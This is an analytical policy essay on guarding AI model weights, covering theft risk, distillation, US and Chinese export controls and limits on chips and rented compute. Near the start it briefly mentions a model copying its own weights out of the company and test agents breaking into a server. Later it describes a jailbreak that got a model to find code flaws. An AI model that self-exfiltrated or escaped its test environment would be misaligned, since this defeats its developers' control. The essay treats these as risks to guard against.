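Insiders could steal either uranium or model weights. An insider at a uranium plant has to carry out kilograms of metal, perhaps over many visits, and each removal leaves a gap in the plant's accounts. Someone with full access to the weights has to copy them only once. RAND recommends letting as few people as possible read the weights file. Most people who work with a model only need to send it requests or run experiments on it, which they can do through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

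An unreleased model could itself act as an insider, a risk that a uranium store doesn't have. Meta lists "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, among the dangers it does not yet know how to measure. OpenAI's agents broke into a Hugging Face server during a test of their hacking ability. Copying out a terabyte of weights is a different task, but a developer that builds a model to study its hacking ability should not assume that the test machines will contain it.

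### Turning file size into an obstacle

RAND considers the large size of weights files an advantage for defenders because it makes copying easier to notice or prevent. A terabyte takes a few hours to copy over a fast, unrestricted connection, but it can take years if the machines that hold the weights can send out only a small amount of data each day.

The limit must be large enough for the data the machines need to send for legitimate work, which is mostly text. RAND estimates that three words are about four tokens, and an English word with its space takes about six bytes, so ten million tokens are about 7.5 million words, or 45 megabytes. The table applies this conversion to three illustrative levels of use and assumes that a thief could use the entire daily allowance.

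| Use of the model | Tokens sent out per day | Data limit per day | Time to smuggle out 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small team studying it | 10 million | 45 MB | 61 years |
| Daily use across a company | 10 billion | 45 GB | 22 days |
| A large public service | 1 trillion | 4.5 TB | 5 hours |

The limit protects a model well if only a few people study it, but is almost useless if the public uses it. This difference is probably the best technical argument for "build but do not release". A developer that uses its unreleased model throughout the company loses most of the benefit.

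The limit applies only to the network, so guards still have to stop people from walking out with a disk. It also has to cover every machine that holds the weights, including those that store backups and unfinished versions from training. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model can compress the file first, which might halve the transfer time.

### Distillation

Even if a company guards its weights perfectly, a rival can copy much of its model's ability by training another model on its answers. Answers that show the reasoning step by step are the most useful, because the rival's model can learn the method as well as the result. The rival still needs chips and a model to train, but it avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

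Companies often distill their own models, which is legitimate, but distilling someone else's model against its terms of use is disputed. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that this had happened to them. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories had 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer might also reach, so no single account had to look suspicious. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

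In April the White House made the same accusation in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and can remove the limits built into the originals.

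The most detailed accusation came in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. They said distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They also said the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams, and hid the origin of their requests by sending them through a grey market of middlemen known as "transfer stations", using software that switched to another route when one was blocked.

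The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million, arguing that it left out the real cost of the data obtained by distillation. If they are right, the figure is weaker evidence of how cheaply a company could reach the same level without a stronger model to learn from.

The agencies date the distillation for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the American models used includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 had come out months earlier, so GPT-5 can at most have helped train later versions. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so Moonshot had no need to evade anything to use it. The American companies are also the alleged victims, the likely source of much of the evidence, and commercial rivals of the accused. None of this refutes the main charge, which fits what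 three companies had reported separately, but it is a reason not to treat the agencies' estimate of how much the Chinese companies depend on distillation as settled.

American companies also train models on competitors' output. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models.

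Providers can make distillation harder but probably cannot stop it while they sell access. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs that CISA and other agencies recommend watching for, such as accounts that work around the clock and new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits. The agencies suggest giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers or switching them to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers without knowing why. New weaknesses also keep appearing. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported a flaw at OpenAI that could have made distilling its models cheaper.

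Nuclear power has no real equivalent. A power station can sell electricity for decades without any customer learning to make its fuel.

The scale of the distillation campaigns is also some evidence that these six companies did not have the weights of the latest American models. A company with those weights would have less reason to pay for billions of tokens through middlemen. The campaigns are weak evidence about whether the Chinese state has stolen weights, because it might steal a model for its own use without sharing it with any company.

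### How a restricted model's abilities can spread

A rival can distill only a model it can query, so a model that stays on its developer's machines and has no outside users is safe from distillation. A model with secret weights can still answer queries from millions of outside users a day, so "unreleased" has a stricter meaning here than companies usually give it.

Giving access only to vetted partners lies between the two, and Anthropic's models show how capabilities can still spread. According to Engadget, Anthropic limited Mythos, its strongest cybersecurity model, to members of Project Glasswing, then created Fable to bring some of the same capabilities to the public. The three agencies accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 dates from June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so if the agencies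 are right, the copying took less than two months. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so anyone can now download it, along with any capabilities it gained from Fable.

This doesn't mean that Kimi K3 has Mythos's dangerous skills. Fable refuses some requests, and a copier cannot learn directly from answers that a model never gives. But the agencies say programming is one of the things Moonshot was copying, and programming is hard to separate from hacking. A developer that keeps its dangerous model unreleased but sells a weaker model made from it should assume that some of the ability will spread.

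Employees can also pass on what they know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that improve models, which employees keep in code, documents, messages and their own heads. An employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. RAND contrasts these insights with weights, which a company can gather in one place and guard. A rival who learns such a technique still needs chips to train its own model, just as a state that learned how to enrich uranium still needed a plant.

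### When building and withholding is safer than not building

For a developer that holds a dangerous model, the expected harm is p × q × H, where p is the chance that the weights get out, q is the chance that whoever gets them can use them, and H is the harm that follows. B is the harm that studying the model prevents. For example, the developer might use the model to find and repair software flaws before attackers find them, or learn how to detect misuse of similar models. Building and withholding the model is safer than not building it if B is larger than p × q × H. Nobody can reliably estimate all four quantities, but some conditions clearly favor one choice.

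How soon others will build the same thing affects both H, the harm a theft would add, and B, the benefit of studying the model. If open models will soon catch up, a theft adds less harm, and studying the model in the meantime helps people prepare. If every capable developer has decided to withhold the ability, H is much larger, and B is smaller because there is less to prepare for.

The kind of danger a model poses determines which thieves its developer most needs to guard against. If the main danger is that the model would help amateurs make a known pathogen, holding it at level 3 may be defensible, because amateurs cannot break into a company at that level and a state that could may already have the scientists it needs. A state that stole the model could still pass it on or lose control of it, though. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is different, because the states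 most able to steal it are also the ones that would most like to use it. Level 3 would protect that model only if those states did not try very hard to steal it.

How well a developer can protect an unreleased model also depends on how the developer uses it. A small team studying it on isolated machines can tightly limit outgoing data, but a company that gives every engineer access cannot. If the developer sells a weaker version, others can copy part of the model's ability through distillation, which means training their own model on the weaker version's outputs.

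The risk of theft also grows over time. If it is 5 per cent a year, it is about 2.5 per cent over six months but 23 per cent over five years. A developer can limit this risk by deleting the weights when the study ends, which takes seconds if it knows where every copy is. Owners of highly enriched uranium can't do the same, because diluting it leaves the material partly enriched. However, deleting the weights would throw away the result of an expensive training run, and none of Meta's levels requires it.

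Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah. Meta plans to give authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of models "as appropriate", which leaves the decision with Meta. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that it could be dangerous if his competitors keep their most powerful models secret. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and Meta now keeps Muse Wonder closed. But a company that withholds a dangerous model can still use it, and security against theft does not limit that use.

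## Can export law control weights as it controls goods?

A developer decides for itself how well to guard a dangerous model. Governments can add a legal duty to guard it, and the nearest tool is export control, which forbids companies to send certain items to foreign buyers without a licence. Export control works well for machines such as centrifuges, which have to be shipped in crates that customs officers can open.

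A file can leave the country without a physical shipment, so export control of information relies on threatening the people who hold it with fines or prison if they send it abroad without a licence. The threat works best when there are few holders, the government knows who they are, and they have a lot to lose. It does little to prevent theft, because a thief would not apply for a licence anyway.

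American export rules have covered information for decades. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main ones, the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, an engineer who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California may have exported it to the colleague's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But with few exceptions, once a program or research result is public, nobody needs a licence to send it anywhere.

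### Encryption in the 1990s

Export law can work badly for code, as the US government found when it tried to keep strong encryption from leaving the country. Until 1996 the government classed encryption software as a munition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon turned up abroad. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

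The law also treated paper and disks differently. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book, which could be exported freely. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it into working software.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 because the State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge held that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled, two to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, which voided the panel's ruling, but the Clinton administration relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Companies could then sell encryption of any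 strength to most foreign customers after a review, and anyone could post source code online if they notified the government. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

Export controls on encryption failed against hobbyists, but for years they worked against companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had a lot to lose by breaking the law, so it gave foreign users 40-bit encryption keys while users in the United States got 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French student broke one of the short keys in about eight days on spare computers. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, writes that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. The history of encryption controls supports this, except for products that people get from a large company.

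Keeping weights at home denies foreigners much more than keeping encryption software at home did. Foreigners hardly needed an American encryption program, since anyone with a good textbook could write a strong one, but very few organisations can repeat a large training run.

Weights also have a weaker claim to be speech than source code does. The judges in *Bernstein* relied on programmers reading source code to exchange ideas, and people don't read weights. A trillion one-byte weights, printed as two characters each at 3,000 characters to a page, would fill about 670 million pages. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections.

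### The rule nobody enforced

The Biden administration issued the first American export control on AI model weights in its last week, in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule dealt mostly with chips, but it also required licences for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models of any size and closed models weaker than the best open one.

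Restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But the exemption tied the limit of the control to the best model that any developer in the world had published, so a Chinese company could in effect have freed American models from the rule by publishing a stronger one.

The rule would also have covered few transactions. Companies that keep a model closed seldom give foreigners the weights, but they do copy them to data centers abroad. The rule would therefore mainly have governed where American developers and their cloud partners could run their models.

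In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in a new rule about remote access to AI chips. Before that, in June 2026, former White House official Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on models.

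### Eighteen days without Fable

By then the same administration had imposed a much harsher control. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

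Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way around the model's built-in protections. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and said it turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The law firm Steptoe adds that in one case the model also showed how a flaw could be exploited. This is more worrying, though far short of a model that will attack anything on request.

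Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. Such letters are quick to issue and avoid public consultation. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The letter's legal basis was shaky. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it cited a regulation on military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner. The letter also did not explain which military uses the models would serve.

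The bigger question is whether answering a prompt exports anything. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. "Release" here means revealing the technology or code to a foreigner, not publishing weights. BIS wrote in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service that the rules don't cover. A Fable user sends and receives text but never sees the weights.

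Commerce could argue that distillation lets users extract the technology through a model's answers. The Harvard Law Review counters with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can reconstruct something like a program's source code from its machine-readable form, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the machine-readable form as a deemed export. That is a good reading of the regulations, but the facts of the two cases are less similar. Reverse engineering software this way is slow, whereas American agencies allege that Chinese companies have distilled American models on an industrial scale. Still, a distiller never obtains the weights that the letter named.

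Other legal routes have problems too. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item, but that would cover only some answers, not a whole model. The president's sanctions powers reach some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials". Anthropic might also invoke the exception for published software, though its customers have never received the software.

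The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably is a release. Export law is therefore strongest when the weights themselves are transferred, but Commerce's concern about Fable's users was not about a transfer of weights.

On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued. Three days later Commerce exempted "trusted partners", which restored Mythos for a small group of American organisations. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's announcement that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that Commerce's AI laboratory had tested. Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The courts may now never decide whether the letter was lawful. The government also changed course before a final ruling in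 the cases of *The Progressive* and Bernstein.

Washington soon controlled access without a letter. TAG24's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe describes advanced AI as "digital nuclear weapons"* reports that OpenAI agreed to let the government vet customers one by one when it launched GPT-5.6. Steptoe puts the first group at about 20 organisations, on a list that outsiders could not see or apply to join. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the long-term default.

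### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the test for large models. A company would need a licence to export a model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of these conditions:

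- The developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max already meet the size condition, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A company could avoid that condition by training a model with 1.9 trillion weights, but the ranking condition could still apply. The ranking condition is also the only one that adjusts as the field advances, because it always covers ten models, while a fixed number of operations covers more and more ordinary models as chips improve.

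The draft also bans some exports outright, including models trained on what China classes as "core data" and AI that writes and adapts malicious code to attack critical systems.

*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, shows how the same model could fall under different rules depending on how it reaches foreigners. The table compares its reading with the American letter from June.

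| What the developer does | Commerce's letter to Anthropic | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Answers foreigners' requests from servers at home | Licence required | Outside the controls |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights | Licence required | Licence required |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Licence required | Licence required, possibly automatic |
| Publishes the weights | Did not arise | Automatic licence proposed |

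The two governments took opposite approaches because they feared different things. Commerce restricted the use of Fable because it worried about what a foreigner could do with it. The Chinese draft protects the technology itself but lets Chinese companies sell access to it, so it would do little about a foreign criminal who misuses a restricted model through a Chinese website. The draft also exempts lightweight versions that run on a phone or laptop, but the ministry has not defined "lightweight" in any detail.

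China's draft controls exempt technology already in the public domain, including through open-source publication, but leave unclear whether first publishing a very large open-weight model needs permission. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the commerce ministry says open-source technology would get immediate clearance upon filing. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* whether this filing will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI.

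ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies, such as rare-earth processing, that China dominates and can use as leverage over other countries. An automatic licence could also become a source of leverage, because the government can stop granting it automatically. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse by malicious groups and keep AI under human control.

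Consultation on China's proposed export controls closed on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, says the final scope is still to come, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described a proposal two days later. One part has applied since 16 October. It requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including any licence that lets a foreign customer use a model's weights. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing is gathering data to help it decide what to license.

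### The case against controlling models

*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues that governments can restrict a model but not its abilities. Its main evidence is what happened after Anthropic limited the first version of Mythos to a few organisations in April 2026. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, reported that they had achieved comparable results on the same code by running several older open-weight models in parallel. The Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its own combination of models matched both Mythos and Fable.

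These results show that much of the ability had already spread, though they prove less than R Street suggests. The security firms were searching code in which Mythos had already found flaws, and a flaw is much easier to find when you know there is one. All three companies also sell AI products or services and have an interest in the claim. A fairer test would give the cheaper models code that nobody had examined and count the flaws they found.

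R Street also says the June shutdown pushed customers towards China. Z.AI released its open-weight GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the letter, and its founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction" of American models. The timing favoured Z.AI, but the letter can't have caused a release only a day later, and R Street gives no figure for the customers who left. R Street puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models, but US government evaluators, according to National Law Review, judged it about level with an American model released six months earlier.

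The damage to trust is easier to believe. At a summit that same month, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both the economies that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it. Governments that want AI no foreign power can switch off have mostly turned to open weights, so a Chinese licensing system threatens those governments as well. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from CNAS, another Washington think tank, covers the implications for AI sovereignty.

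Controls on open-weight models face a further objection. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that they would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home. Export controls in general do little about domestic misuse because they sort people by nationality. They cover a French doctor but not an American who wants to break into a hospital's computers.

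### Making a model secret from the start

CIA director John Ratcliffe said on 30 June that it would not be misplaced to call the most advanced models "digital nuclear weapons". If officials took the comparison literally, they could turn to the "born secret" doctrine for nuclear information, a stronger law than export control.

Zhang and Henderson think the doctrine might cover weights. If training has encoded nuclear secrets in an open-weight model and users can extract them, the weights could be restricted from that moment. For a closed model whose filters work, perhaps only the forbidden answers would be restricted. Developers would also find it hard to claim they did not know of the danger. In the *Progressive* case, the judge more or less assumed that the publisher had reason to expect harm once the government had shown that the information was dangerous, and AI companies have publicly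 warned that their models may become dangerous in this way.

The doctrine would be hard to apply to a real model. Nobody knows how to remove nuclear knowledge cleanly from a trained model, so the government would have to classify all of it, including its unrelated abilities. Everyone who handled the weights might then need a security clearance. The rule would also penalize testing, because a developer that tested its model and found nuclear secrets would have a legal problem, while a careless rival could claim ignorance. It would not bind developers in other countries, whose published models Americans can download.

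The doctrine also covers the wrong subject, since a nuclear secret is of little use without fissile material. A leaked model could do more harm in hacking, but no such doctrine exists there, and Congress would have to write one. Zhang and Henderson want clear thresholds and official guidance on testing, but they end by doubting that restricting information is the right approach at all, and suggest that governments might do better to act further downstream.

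### What a government can still reach

Access to a hosted model is the easiest thing to control. A letter to one company cut off hundreds of millions of people from Fable within hours, and the government was able to reverse the decision 18 days later. No control on weights can be undone like that. But controlling access works only while the developer alone holds the weights, and the American government's authority to do it is doubtful unless the company cooperates or Congress passes a clearer law.

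A government can keep weights from spreading only before they are first published. China is building a system that would at least notify officials before its largest models are released. The United States has nothing similar, because its export rules do not cover published software, and requiring a licence to publish would raise the First Amendment question that Bernstein's case left unsettled. Even with such a system, each government could stop only its own developers from publishing.

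Khawam argues that export controls on published weights can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting is the most obvious one left, since most users rent the largest models from companies, and a government can forbid those companies to offer them. American officials have discussed holding companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". More than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. A hosting ban would probably bind mainly large companies, as the encryption rules did with Netscape.

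When a developer never releases its dangerous model, export law can also limit which employees see the weights based on their nationality, but nationality is a poor way to choose whom to exclude. Klaus Fuchs was a foreigner at Los Alamos, but two other Soviet spies there, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were American citizens.

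## Can control of AI chips replace control of fissile material before a model is trained?

Governments can control chips more easily than weights, because chips are physical goods that must be manufactured and shipped. Like controls on fissile material, chip controls apply before the dangerous weapon or model exists. If only a few organisations could gather enough chips to train a dangerous model, governments would need to monitor only those few.

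### Chips as centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons to control compute instead of the other inputs to AI:

- A large training run is hard to hide, because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a large data center that uses a great deal of power.
- A seller can refuse to hand over a chip.
- Engineers can measure processing power and report it as a number that others can check.
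- A few companies dominate the key steps in making AI chips, and they cannot quickly expand production.

One comparison between compute and uranium matches AI chips with centrifuges, data centers with enrichment plants, training operations with separative work, and finished weights with enriched uranium. Both kinds of facility have a maximum rate of work, measured in separative work units a year for an enrichment plant and operations a second for a data center. Anyone who knows that rate can calculate the most the facility could have produced since a given date.

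IAEA inspectors monitor both the enrichment plant and the uranium that comes out of it, so if they lose track of one they may still find the other. A government can count the chips that go into a data center, but it cannot account for the model weights that come out, so chip control covers only the equipment and not what it produces.

### Who can make the chips

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone can train a model on it. The table lists the main ones for the most advanced chips.

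| Step | What happens | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits | Nvidia, with Google, AMD and others |
| Lithography | A machine projects the pattern onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML of the Netherlands alone |
| Fabrication | A factory builds up the circuits layer by layer | TSMC of Taiwan, with Samsung and Intel behind it |
| Memory | Stacks of fast memory chips feed data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |

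Lithography is the tightest chokepoint, since only one company, ASML, sells extreme ultraviolet machines, and the Dutch government has never let it export them to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, prints fine patterns with older machines by exposing the silicon several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. Kemp's point that rising industrial skill wears away such barriers could still apply here, though it may take longer because an extreme ultraviolet machine is far harder to copy than a 1960s centrifuge. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

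Chinese companies still relied heavily on foreign chips in late 2026. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented in foreign data centers supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November. They supplied about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because Chinese-made chips sit in much smaller clusters. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the successors to its H100, in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

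Chinese firms also design their own chips and have had foreign factories make them. Until November, a factory could export such a chip without a licence by certifying it. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung began to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi after new American rules closed this route. Suppliers of a widely available good could not put that kind of pressure on their customers, who would buy elsewhere.

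### How many chips a large training run takes

Both China's draft export catalogue and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule set a limit at 10^26 operations. The number of chips needed to reach it in 90 days depends on two assumptions. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that people in the field use as a unit of compute, can do about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. In a real training run it does perhaps 40 per cent of that, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so:

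10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 = 3.1 × 10^21 operations per chip

10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) = about 32,000 chips

The 40 per cent figure is roughly right. Meta reported that its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, which works out at about 35 per cent of the chips' peak speed. At that rate the run would need about 37,000 chips.

With 750 chips, the same run would take far longer:

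750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about 10.6 years

Power demand also differs. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that. A cluster of 32,000 chips therefore needs about 45 megawatts, which a grid operator would notice. The 750 chips need about one megawatt, which would not stand out in an ordinary commercial building.

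### The rule on rented chips

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on rented chips that sets its limit at almost exactly this smaller number. From 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and soon afterwards Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed the list of top importers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this happened because Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in data centers in nearby countries.

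The rule measures processing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The rule's limit is 12,000,000 TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

ChinaTalk gives the same figure, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate of about 750. Because the unit includes the number of bits, a company cannot get more from its allowance by using numbers with fewer bits, and a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. But the 10.6 years would fall by about half if the developer trained with 8-bit numbers, because the same chip can do about twice as many operations with them.

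A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center abroad that it knows will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centers. Otherwise a Chinese company could rent 750 chips in each of 43 places and connect them for a single run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the duty continues after the sale, so a data center that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs permission too.

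Enforcement falls mostly on suppliers. They must find out who owns a data center's customers, and if the data center will not tell them, the law presumes they know about a forbidden use. According to Katten, the rule also covers customers elsewhere that train models for a Chinese company. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Because BIS thinks Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil carry a high risk of diversion, it also requires a licence for any advanced chip going to those countries, unless the buyer is American. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

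The rule's stated aim is to undermine the ability of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A limit of 750 chips does this by a wide margin, since Mistral trained its largest model on 3,800 newer, faster chips, at least five times the limit.

The rule has several weak points:

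- No licence is needed for chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A recommender and a chatbot can run on the same chips, so BIS would have to check what the chips are doing.
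- ChinaTalk reads the rule as leaving out data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. It expects BIS to clarify the point.
- BIS will decide on licences case by case and has not published the factors it will weigh.
- BIS may lack the legal authority. It used to treat cloud computing as outside its rules and, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, had backed a bill to change the law. It now claims that a rule of 2023 already forbade the practice, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

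The Chinese companies that rent the chips have no duties under the rule. They could challenge BIS's authority in court, but an American or Asian data center owner that stands to lose a large customer is more likely to do so.

### Sales to China

BIS had already opened a narrow route for sales when it was closing the rental route. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory. BIS now reviews these applications case by case. Among other things, the conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

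The cap ties the quantity China may buy to American demand, so a larger American market means a larger allowance. The nuclear suppliers' conditions depend on the buyer, not on the size of the supplier's home market.

Companies that are allowed to apply for chips do not always get them. A House of Representatives disclosure in November showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. It estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s abroad, a stock that the H200s would have roughly doubled. On the assumptions used above, 1.2 million chips are enough for about 37 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. The real number would be much smaller, because companies also use many of their chips to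 answer customers' requests.

### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that they took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would need more than 10,000 chips, while 140,000 would be enough for four such runs. No agency keeps accounts of chips as the IAEA does of uranium, though chips may be easy to count in principle.

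Prosecutors know about some of the smuggling. American authorities have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments cited in DTL's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The statement was mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese companies and was once Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia.

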